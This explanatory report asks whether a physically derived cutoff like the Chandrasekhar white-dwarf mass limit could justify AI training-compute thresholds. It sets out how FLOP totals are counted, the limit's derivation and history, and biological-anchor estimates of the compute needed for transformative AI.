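# Can a Derived Limit Like Chandrasekhar's Justify Compute Thresholds for AI?

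## The question and the terms it uses

A developer trains an AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, through a huge number of arithmetic operations. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. Some lawmakers now use this total to decide which models a law covers, and a legal cutoff of this kind is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and American measures have used 10^26.

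Critics call these numbers arbitrary because a model just over the line differs little from one just under it, and because the figures are suspiciously round. Physics has a cutoff that looks less arbitrary. A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a burnt-out star, can support itself against its own gravity only up to about 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. This limit, named after the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, follows from the constants of nature rather than being chosen.

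The complaint about arbitrariness combines two questions. The scientific question is whether anyone can calculate, from a theory of how machines learn, a critical amount of compute at which models change in kind or become dangerous. The other is whether a rule needs such a calculation to justify it. Answering one does not settle the other. If a critical amount existed, a legislature might still have good reason to set its threshold well below it, as engineers rate a bridge below the load that would break it. If no critical amount exists, that is a problem for the present thresholds only if legal cutoffs in general need derivations.

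### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In this report, FLOP refers to a total number of operations, and FLOP per second to a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed would then be the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate the total for one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at its rated speed, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

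For language models there is a short cut that needs no information about chips. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way to the model's prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

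6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well over the European line and under 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists it among the models above 10^25. (In models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, only those parameters enter the sum.)

Regulators do the arithmetic in the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain worked examples. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, one of them assigns 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the same figure the formula gives. Another example starts from the hardware and converts 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That assumes the chips run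 at about half their rated top speed, which is sensible because they spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other.

Multiplying a model's size by the amount of its training data discards information about the balance between them. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a model of about one billion parameters can reach that figure on a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would need about 17 trillion tokens. A model with ten billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would use the same amount of compute, but the two models would not be equally capable. Anyone deriving a critical amount of compute would have to explain why the product of size and data should matter more than the balance between them.

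There is also some dispute about which operations to count. Most go into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples, usually added around 1% in the cases Heim and Koessler knew of, and at most about 14%, so they recommend counting pretraining alone. A recital of the AI Act counts every stage, including generating synthetic data. The choice made little difference to the total in 2024, but it may make a large one now that developers train models at length to reason before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, finds too little public data on this later training to establish a trend.

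### What the count leaves out

Two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do, mainly because training methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per operation. A method twice as efficient reaches the same ability with half the operations:

Old method: 10^25 FLOP for a given ability.
New method: 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same ability.

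In this example, the developer has gone from the European threshold to half of it with no loss in performance. The usual correction is to measure effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the old method. Epoch AI also points out that calling the gain "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because much of it may come from better data.

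A legislature could set its threshold in effective compute for a fixed reference year, much as a statute can index a sum of money to inflation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses a cutoff of "1e25 of 2023-level effective compute" as an example. But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The calculation depends on a chosen test of ability, and the measured gains can differ from test to test. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that a new method helps large models more than small ones, in which case no single factor would convert old operations into new ones.

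Distillation is a particularly efficient way to get more capability from fewer operations. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Those drafting a law would have to decide whether to count that compute toward the student's total, which could change the total by a factor of about thirty and move the model across a threshold.

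The other large omission is inference compute, the operations a finished model uses when people run it. One request uses far less compute than a training run, but the requests of hundreds of millions of users can together use more. More importantly for a threshold, developers and users can trade one kind of compute for the other. They can make a model more capable without any more training compute by having it reason at length, or by asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer.

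### Where a cutoff can come from

A derived threshold is a cutoff, calculated from theory and measured constants, at which behaviour changes in kind. For example, a ruler pushed slowly over the edge of a desk stays at rest until more than half of it is past the edge, and then it falls. That halfway point can be calculated in advance from the law of the lever.

A riverside town may know from past floods that water enters the high street when the gauge reads four metres. This is an empirical threshold, which means it comes from data and stays valid as long as the conditions behind the data do not change. If someone dredges the channel, the old figure is no longer reliable.

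A conventional threshold is a cutoff that people choose by agreement because they need one somewhere. A hotel's eleven o'clock checkout is an example. Nothing happens to a room at eleven, and half past ten would work as well, but the cleaners need a set time to start. Such a threshold need not be arbitrary in the sense the critics intend. Practical reasons rule out checkout at three in the morning and narrow the choice to a few hours in the late morning, when any time will do.

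These labels describe where a number comes from, not how useful it is. The town would be foolish to ignore its gauge until a hydrologist had derived the four metres. But a number's origin affects how it can fail. A derived threshold fails if the theory or one of its assumptions is false, just as a ruler with a coin taped to one end tips at a different point. An empirical threshold can become outdated, and a conventional one can stop serving the purpose for which people agreed on it.

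The Chandrasekhar limit is a fully derived threshold. The formula in *Astrophysical Naturalness* (2015) contains the speed of light, Planck's constant, the strength of gravity, the mass of the proton and a pure number of about 3.1. The only term that describes the star itself is the ratio of electrons to protons and neutrons combined. The formula does not include the star's age or how it gained its mass.

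A compute threshold with the same standing as Chandrasekhar's limit would need measurable constants, a point at which ability or danger jumps, and a theory that predicts a model's ability from the number of operations used to train it. Algorithmic efficiency is the obvious obstacle, because a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations. The formula would have to include the training method, as Chandrasekhar's includes the star's composition, or the theory would have to give a bound that no method could beat.

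### Triggers and bans

How much justification a cutoff needs depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. Most thresholds in force or under debate require the developer to notify an authority, test the model or report incidents. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in this role, as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. They think the right level is highly uncertain, and they do not want compute alone to determine which safeguards a model finally needs. They would still allow precautionary safeguards that a regulator can lift once tests show them to be unnecessary.

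A trigger can be somewhat wrong without great harm. If it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests, and the tests reveal the mistake. If a ban catches a harmless model, the model is never built and nobody discovers the mistake, so a ban needs stronger grounds. Some sceptics accept the lighter use. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls compute thresholds fine for ensuring that the leading laboratories talk to the government, but rejects them for regulation that could impose real costs on developers.

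Proposed bans set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the cutoffs in proposed international agreements and finds four outright prohibitions, which range a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes stopping training at 10^25 FLOP, where two of the other proposals would only begin to require a licence. This disagreement suggests that no one has identified a critical amount of compute.

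Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Their draft treaty would still require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24. Some openly available models had already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24. They also concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. But because they consider the danger to be human extinction, they argue that setting the limit too high would do vastly more harm than setting it too low, so not knowing the right limit is a reason to set it low.

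This is a serious argument for a ban without a derivation, but it depends heavily on the estimate of the danger. A reader who thinks the danger is remote can use the same ignorance to argue for a high threshold or none. Scher and colleagues also recognize that a fixed number will not stay valid by itself, because better methods would keep increasing what 10^24 operations can achieve. They would therefore restrict research into training algorithms as well. In the terms used above, their threshold is empirical and uncertain, and they propose to keep it valid by forbidding people to change the conditions it depends on.

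### Earlier comparisons with stars

A few writers have already compared AI models to stars, for other purposes. *What if bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster?*, an AI-assisted piece in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions, argues that large models go out of date faster than small ones because they fit the culture of their moment so closely, much as large stars burn brighter and collapse sooner. The piece criticizes the economics of OpenAI's spending on data centres. It doesn't calculate a critical size or discuss regulation.

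The physicist Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer, since he does calculate a limit. If identical servers are piled up at constant density, the pile's mass grows in proportion to the number of servers, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number. Eventually the radius is so small for the mass that the pile becomes a black hole. With Nvidia's servers, this happens at roughly 10^37 chips. Roberts is responding to people who imagine an AI with unlimited powers, and he wants to show that unlimited computation is physically impossible.

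His limit is a derived threshold, but it is useless as a legal one. By his comparison, training GPT-4 took on the order of 10^4 chips, so the limit is about 33 orders of magnitude above anything a regulator would encounter. It restricts how much hardware can sit in one place, whereas a compute threshold counts operations, and a smaller cluster can reach the same count by running longer. It also doesn't measure what a model can do.

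Nobody seems to have applied the Chandrasekhar limit itself to AI rules in print. This report uses it as a test case because it is a cutoff with an unusually clean derivation, and one can look for a counterpart to each step in machine learning.

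## How the Chandrasekhar limit is derived

In a star like the Sun, fusion keeps the core hot, and the pressure of the hot gas balances the weight of the layers above. When the fuel runs out, the star sheds its outer layers and its core remains as a white dwarf, with about the mass of the Sun and the volume of the Earth. A white dwarf has no fusion to replace the heat it radiates, so it cools indefinitely, but it does not collapse. Its support must therefore come from something other than heat, and a weakness in that support limits its mass.

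### Pressure without heat

In matter this dense, atoms break up into bare nuclei and loose electrons. The electrons obey the Pauli exclusion principle, a rule of quantum mechanics that no two electrons can be in the same state. Chandrasekhar's Nobel lecture, *On Stars, Their Evolution and Their Stability* (1983), states this as a limit of two electrons in each "cell" of volume h^3, where h is Planck's constant and the volume measures position and momentum together. Squeezing the electrons into less space leaves fewer cells at low momentum, so some electrons have to occupy cells at higher momentum.

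Electrons with high momentum exert a strong pressure on their surroundings, called degeneracy pressure. It depends on how densely the electrons are packed and hardly at all on temperature, so it persists even at absolute zero.

The crowding rule also gives a rough figure for the momentum. If there are n electrons per unit volume, each has a space about n^(-1/3) across, and its momentum p is about

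p ≈ ħ n^(1/3),

where ħ is h divided by 2π. Halving the distance between electrons doubles their momentum.

Nuclei add almost nothing to this pressure, because they are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly at the same momentum. The electrons therefore support a star whose mass is nearly all in its nuclei, which is why the final formula contains the ratio between the two.

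### Why the radius drops out

The pressure of a gas is roughly the number of particles per unit volume, times their momentum, times their speed. Suppose a white dwarf shrinks to half its radius. Its volume falls to an eighth, so its density rises eightfold, and the electrons' momentum doubles. What happens to their speed depends on how fast they were already moving:

Halving a star's radius packs its electrons 8 times as densely and doubles their momentum. If the electrons are slow, their speed doubles as well, so the pressure rises 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 times. If they are already moving near the speed of light, their speed can barely rise, so the pressure rises only about 8 × 2 = 16 times.

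In general, pressure grows as density^(5/3) when the electrons are slow and as density^(4/3) when they are fast.

The pressure needed to hold up a star of mass M and radius R is about GM^2/R^4, where G is the gravitational constant. Halving the radius multiplies this pressure by 16. So when the electrons are slow, a shrinking star gains more pressure than it needs and is pushed back out, while an expanding star loses too much pressure and falls back. Every mass therefore has a stable radius, which is proportional to M^(-1/3), so heavier white dwarfs are smaller.

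For one solar mass, Chandrasekhar gives a radius of about 1.3% of the Sun's, or 8,800 kilometres, and an average density of 700 kilograms per cubic centimetre. But the slow-electron formula is already failing at this mass. The fastest electrons at the centre have a momentum of 1.29 times their mass times the speed of light, which works out to 79% of the speed of light. (The lecture has 63%, apparently the square of the right figure.)

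With fast electrons, both the pressure available and the pressure needed increase 16-fold when the radius halves, so shrinking no longer helps. If the pressure was too low at one radius, it is too low by the same proportion at every smaller radius, and the star keeps contracting. If the pressure was more than enough, the star expands until its electrons slow down, and it settles at a stable radius.

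Which of these outcomes occurs depends only on the mass. Doubling the mass at a fixed radius quadruples the pressure needed to balance gravity, but it raises the pressure of fast electrons only by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. So above some mass, gravity exceeds the pressure at every radius.

### Putting in the numbers

An estimate of that mass takes only a few lines. Take a star of N nucleons (protons and neutrons), and suppose for now that it has one electron for each. A fast electron's energy is its momentum times the speed of light c, and the spacing between electrons is about R/N^(1/3). The two energies to compare are

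energy of motion per electron ≈ ħc N^(1/3) / R,
gravitational energy per nucleon ≈ G N m_p^2 / R,

where m_p is the mass of a proton. Setting them equal cancels R and leaves

N = (ħc / G m_p^2)^(3/2).

The quantity in brackets is about 1.7 × 10^38, a pure number that is huge because gravity between two protons is so weak. Raising it to the power 3/2 gives 2.2 × 10^57 nucleons. At 1.67 × 10^-27 kilograms each, they weigh 3.7 × 10^30 kilograms, or 1.85 times the mass of the Sun.

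This is already close to the right answer, although the only astronomical input is the Sun's mass, used at the end as a unit.

Two refinements turn the estimate into the actual limit. One is to count the electrons properly. Let mu_e be the number of nucleons per electron; it is the inverse of the ratio that appeared in the formula in *Astrophysical Naturalness*. A star of N nucleons then has N/mu_e electrons, and repeating the calculation with that number divides the limiting mass by mu_e^2. The other is to replace the rough average density with a real profile, in which the pressure at each depth supports exactly the weight above it. That requires solving a differential equation numerically, and it multiplies the estimate by 3.098. Chamel, Perot and colleagues (2021), in *Electron Captures and Stability of White Dwarfs*, write out the full formula, which comes to

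M = 3.098 × (ħc/G)^(3/2) / (m^2 mu_e^2) ≈ 5.8 / mu_e^2 solar masses.

Here m is the average mass of a nucleon inside a nucleus, which is slightly less than that of a free proton.

### How much composition matters

Most white dwarfs consist of carbon and oxygen, the products of burning helium. A carbon nucleus has 12 nucleons and comes with 6 electrons, and oxygen has 16 and 8, so mu_e is 2 for either element or any mixture of them:

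5.8 / 2^2 ≈ 1.46 solar masses.

The more familiar figure of 1.44 comes from Chandrasekhar's own coefficient, 5.76. It differs mostly because he used the mass of a hydrogen atom for each nucleon.

Neon and magnesium have a mu_e of 2, like carbon. Iron is about as far from that value as a real white dwarf could plausibly get. It has 56 nucleons for every 26 electrons, so mu_e is 2.15. The limit is then lower, about 1.26 solar masses, because fewer electrons have to support the same weight.

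For hydrogen, which has one nucleon per electron, the formula would give a much higher limit of 5.8 solar masses. But a star has burnt nearly all its hydrogen by the time it becomes a white dwarf. According to Chamel and colleagues, the outer layers of hydrogen and helium can make up no more than about 1% of the star's mass, because a thicker layer would ignite.

Only one term in the limit varies from star to star, and it changes the limit by about 14% between carbon and iron. This difference comes from the structure of atomic nuclei, which human ingenuity cannot change.

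### How the limit was found

The derivation took several people about five years. In 1926 the Cambridge physicist Ralph Fowler used the exclusion principle to solve a puzzle posed by the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. Eddington had calculated that a white dwarf would need energy to cool. As it cooled, its matter should turn back into ordinary atoms, which take up far more room, but a star without fuel would not have the energy to expand against its own gravity. Fowler answered that the electrons keep a lot of kinetic energy even at absolute zero, so the star can stay compressed.

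Fowler treated the electrons as slow, which meant that a star of any mass could end its life as a white dwarf. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (Bonolis, 2017) describes how later work overturned that conclusion. In 1928 the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel found that fast electrons imply a maximum mass, but he put the result at the end of a paper on metals and it went unnoticed. The following year Wilhelm Anderson, at Tartu in Estonia, objected that Edmund Stoner of Leeds had ignored relativity when calculating white dwarf densities. Anderson's correction gave a maximum of 0.69 solar masses. Stoner redid the work more carefully and in 1930 arrived at 1.10.

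Chandrasekhar was nineteen when he sailed from Bombay that July to study under Fowler. According to Physics Today's *Placing Chandra's work in historical context*, he worked on the problem during the voyage and apparently did not know of Anderson's or Stoner's papers until he reached Cambridge. His two-page paper, *The maximum mass of ideal white dwarfs* (1931), appeared a year later. In it he wrote that the theory leads to "a unique value for the mass". The value is unique because the radius cancels. He calculated it as 0.91 solar masses and took it to be the upper limit.

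Chandrasekhar added the realistic density profile. Blackman (2011), in *Anderson and Stoner Published White Dwarf Mass Limits Before Chandrasekhar*, points out that Anderson and Stoner had both assumed a star of uniform density, in which the pressure does not balance the weight at each depth. Blackman finds Anderson's use of relativity perplexing and possibly wrong, but calls Stoner's paper lucid. He thinks the existence of a limit was already known before Chandrasekhar, whose name belongs to the particular value. Michael Nauenberg, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, makes a stronger claim for Stoner, who had also shown that the critical mass is a maximum because the mass keeps rising with density. Chandrasekhar needed several more months to find a valid argument for that.

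Stoner's cruder model put the limit only about 20% above Chandrasekhar's. A much larger error came from the mu_e of 2.5 that both assumed. Changing it to 2 multiplies both limits by (2.5/2)^2, or 1.56, which raises Chandrasekhar's from 0.91 to about 1.4 solar masses and Stoner's from 1.10 to 1.7. This is probably why some histories give 1.7 as Stoner's figure. The formula has not changed, but a threshold based on the number Chandrasekhar published in 1931 would have been more than a third too low.

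### Eddington's objection

The limit raised the question of what happens to a star above it. Lev Landau, who independently derived a similar limit and published it in 1932, found "no cause preventing the system from collapsing to a point" in quantum theory. He thought this ridiculous, since heavier stars exist, and concluded that quantum mechanics must break down inside them. He had overlooked that ordinary heavy stars are hot, and that heat supports them while their fuel lasts.

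Eddington's attack was more public. In January 1935 Chandrasekhar presented an exact version of his theory to the Royal Astronomical Society in London, and Eddington spoke straight after him. MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute*, an article in the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, reproduces his remarks. Eddington said there should be "a law of Nature" to stop a star from behaving "in this absurd way", by which he meant contracting until its gravity held in its own light. This is a fair description of a black hole, so Eddington had understood the consequence of the theory, but he took it as proof that the premises were false.

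He also made the technical argument that the formula for fast electrons was illegitimate because it combined relativistic mechanics with a non-relativistic quantum theory. In a proper derivation, he said, pressure would grow as density^(5/3) however fast the electrons moved, so every star would again have a stable radius.

Physicists could check this part of Eddington's objection, and later in 1935 Chandrasekhar and the Danish physicist Christian Møller showed that Eddington's own method led to the formula he rejected. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls proved that the pressure of such a gas at a given density does not depend on the shape of its container, which Eddington had doubted. A 1942 paper by Peierls, Paul Dirac and Maurice Pryce traced the objection to a misunderstanding of how physicists use relativity in quantum mechanics. Eddington never conceded. Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli had agreed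 with Chandrasekhar from early on, but according to MacTutor they said they were too busy to enter the argument.

Eddington's position is even stranger because Nauenberg found from their correspondence that Eddington had earlier encouraged Stoner to work out what the same formula implied for stars. MacTutor suggests that Eddington had come to see the limit as a threat to the grand theory of physics he was building.

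No observation available in the 1930s could decide between Chandrasekhar and Eddington, and many astronomers followed Eddington, who was more famous. But because the limit had a derivation, Eddington had to name the step he thought was wrong, and others could then examine that step. Someone who thinks a legislature should have set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 can't do the same, because the threshold has no derivation.

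### Corrections

The formula assumes that the star is cold, does not spin, has no magnetic field, and contains electrons that are unaffected by the nuclei around them. Real stars depart from each of these assumptions, and physicists have calculated most of the consequences.

Electrons and nuclei attract each other, which slightly reduces the pressure. At very high density, electrons also begin to merge with nuclei, which turns protons into neutrons and removes electrons that were helping to support the star. A real white dwarf therefore becomes unstable at a radius of a thousand kilometres or more, whereas the idealized one reaches its limit only as its radius shrinks to zero.

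General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, lowers the limit a little further. It barely changes a white dwarf's structure, but a star near the limit is barely stable, because as it contracts its pressure grows at nearly the same rate as the pressure required to support it. Chandrasekhar found that the small addition to gravity is therefore enough to make the star unstable at a slightly lower mass. In carbon stars, this happens before electrons start merging with nuclei.

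Chamel and colleagues computed the limit for several compositions, in solar masses:

| Composition | Nucleons per electron | Idealized formula | With attraction to nuclei | Full calculation with general relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 2.00 | 1.456 | 1.424 | 1.383 |
| Oxygen | 2.00 | 1.457 | 1.418 | 1.378 |
| Magnesium | 2.00 | 1.458 | 1.406 | 1.350 |
| Iron | 2.15 | 1.259 | 1.184 | 1.111 |

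The corrections all lower the limit, by a total of 5% for carbon and 12% for iron. They all come from known physics, so the refined limit is as much a derived threshold as the simple one.

### Stars that break the limit

Rotation and magnetic fields can instead raise the maximum mass. In a spinning star, the centrifugal effect offsets part of the weight, so the electrons have less to support. A strong enough magnetic field can have a similar effect. In simulations by Chamel and colleagues, white dwarfs with fields of around 10^14 gauss reached about two solar masses, and the heaviest were shaped like doughnuts. The strongest fields astronomers have measured on white dwarfs are about 10^9 gauss. The fields inside could be stronger, but the simple field pattern used in the simulations is unstable, and nobody knows whether such stars exist.

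There is some evidence that white dwarfs heavier than the limit do form. When a carbon-oxygen white dwarf draws matter from a companion star and approaches the limit, its centre becomes dense and hot enough to ignite the carbon, and the whole star explodes as a type Ia supernova. These explosions are similar in brightness, as one would expect if the stars had similar masses when they exploded. In 2003, however, astronomers observed one that was too bright for a star of 1.4 solar masses. The best explanation was a white dwarf of about twice the Sun's mass. Astronomers have since found several more, with estimated masses as high as 2.8 solar masses. The stars may have been spinning fast, or two white dwarfs may have merged and exceeded the limit only briefly.

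Astronomers infer these masses from the light of the explosions, which left no stars to weigh. The masses are still hard to dismiss, because astronomers have now found several cases and ordinary models predict too little light to explain them.

Other white dwarfs explode well below the limit. If a white dwarf collects a layer of helium from its companion, the helium can detonate and send a shock wave inward that ignites the carbon. This can destroy a star of about one solar mass. The Chandrasekhar limit is the mass above which a cold, non-rotating star cannot support itself, not the minimum mass for an explosion.

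Even a perfectly derived limit covers only one way of failing, and a safety rule based on the Chandrasekhar limit would need to account for that. If an authority banned white dwarfs above 1.4 solar masses to prevent stellar explosions, it would miss the ones that detonate at 1.0 and might ban a fast-spinning star that was stable at 1.6.

All the same, the exceptions are modest in size. The heaviest white dwarf that anyone has inferred is about twice the formula's value.

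### Five conditions for a derived limit

The derivation worked because several things were true at once, and a derived compute threshold would need a counterpart to each:

1. The constants are known independently. Physicists measured ħ, c and the proton's mass in laboratories, for reasons that had nothing to do with white dwarfs. If Chandrasekhar had needed to fit his coefficient to the masses of known white dwarfs, he would have had an empirical threshold, and no good reason to trust it for stars unlike those in the sample.

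2. Two opposed effects scale differently with the quantity being limited. The pressure a star needs grows as M^2 and the pressure of fast electrons as M^(4/3), so the two curves must cross. A single effect that grows smoothly has no crossing point, however steep it is. It also matters that both effects depend on the radius in the same way, because otherwise the star could adjust its size and avoid the limit.

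3. Something changes in kind at the limit. Below it, a cold star has a stable radius; above it, there is none. A white dwarf of 1.3 solar masses is smaller and denser than one of 1.2, but both can last indefinitely, and no physicist would draw a line between them.

4. Ingenuity cannot shift the coefficient. In real white dwarfs mu_e stays between 2 and about 2.15. Its counterpart in AI is algorithmic efficiency, which developers are paid to improve. A limit can be perfectly real without meeting this condition, as with the critical mass of a nuclear explosive, which designers can reduce, but then any fixed number holds only for a given design.

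5. The quantity is well defined and measurable. Astronomers inferred the existence of Sirius B, the first white dwarf to attract much attention, from its pull on the bright star Sirius before anyone had seen it, and by 1910 they had put its mass at 0.96 of the Sun's. A kilogram adds the same weight to a star whether it was there from the beginning or arrived later from a companion, so there is no dispute about which kilograms to count.

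## Theoretical attempts to derive a critical amount of compute

For most of the history of computing, the brain was the only known example of general intelligence, so people who wanted to know how much compute an intelligent machine would need began by estimating how much a brain uses. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted strong AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but no one had built strong AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of AI, treats this forecast as the first in a series of similar mistakes.

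### Counting the brain's operations

The most careful version of the estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's main method counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals per second, so the total is very roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it has to run at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, the range Carlsmith finds plausible. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Three of Nvidia's A100 chips are together rated at about that speed.

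Another of his methods starts from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second to match the brain below 10%. Like Chandrasekhar's limit, this ceiling comes from constants that physicists measured for other reasons. But it limits only what a brain can do with its energy, so it can't be used to work out how little compute a better-designed machine would need.

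These figures are speeds, while a compute threshold is a total. One way to convert them is to multiply by the time a person takes to reach full productivity, about 30 years or 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith's whole plausible range becomes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 falls inside this range and the American threshold of 10^26 is at its upper end, but the range is so wide that it would include almost any threshold a legislature might have chosen.

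Carlsmith stresses that none of his methods finds the minimum amount of compute needed, and that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is required. But a legislature that exempts every model below a threshold needs the minimum, because it is assuming that none of those models can be dangerous. Even if a brain manages with 10^24 operations, a machine might still manage with 10^22.

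### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020) used his figures to estimate the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, roughly, AI that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She calls the 10^24 figure the lifetime anchor and is quite sceptical of it. Machines learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She therefore multiplied the anchor by a thousand, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, and still gave the adjusted anchor only a 5% chance of being the right way to think about the problem.

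She put most weight on a formula for a neural network a little larger than a brain:

training compute = F × H × K P^a.

F is the model's speed, which Cotra set at 10^16 FLOP per second, and P is its number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K P^a is the number of training episodes, with K and a taken from experiments on how much data models need as they grow. H is the length of an episode, meaning the number of seconds of activity needed to judge whether a change to the model was an improvement. This might take only a second for predicting the next word, but years for running a research project. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, and this range alone spreads the answer over about eight powers of ten.

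The largest anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first animals. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode. She multiplied a population of 10^21 alive at any time by 10^4 operations per second each, over 10^16 seconds, to get 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Central estimate, in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
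| Brain-sized neural network (three versions, by episode length) | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| Evolution of the brain | 10^41 | 10% |

Another 10% went to a version based on the amount of information in the human genome, and the last 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. All the estimates assume the training methods of 2020. Combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, they gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to the writer Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*.

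Cotra based the bottom of her range on the AI market rather than on biology. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for AlphaStar, and gave less probability to everything up to 10^27 FLOP, because she reasoned that some company would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. This is a reasonable inference about the AI market of 2020, but it would be a weak lower bound on what dangerous AI requires, since it depends on companies having already found the method that needs the least compute.

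### The dispute over biological estimates

Yudkowsky objects that the compute needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders understand about intelligence, and that we know almost nothing about how the two are related. He points out that a brain uses 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He sees no reason to expect the brain's number of operations to be a better guide.

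In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that Cotra's figures were meant as a soft upper bound. He argued that once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will build transformative AI that way or a cheaper way. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute the method, because a cheaper way would only bring the date forward. But an upper bound doesn't support the claim a compute threshold would need, that nothing important happens below the number.

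Yudkowsky doubted even the upper bound, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, so no amount of compute would be enough. He was wrong about this, as developers kept scaling the same broad design and the models kept getting better.

He did better on the dependence on knowledge. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of chips but went badly wrong on algorithms. She had expected training to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the estimate Alexander uses is 3 times. The difference compounds quickly:

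After five years, a requirement of 10^31 FLOP falls to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP if it shrinks by a factor of 1.3 each year, and to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP if it shrinks by a factor of 3 each year.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. The mistake can be corrected in a forecast, and Alexander reports that the correct inputs move a later version of the model's forecast to 2030. The problem is worse for a threshold, because Cotra's compute requirement would keep falling even if she had known the rate exactly, whereas Chandrasekhar's figure stayed right once astronomers had corrected it.

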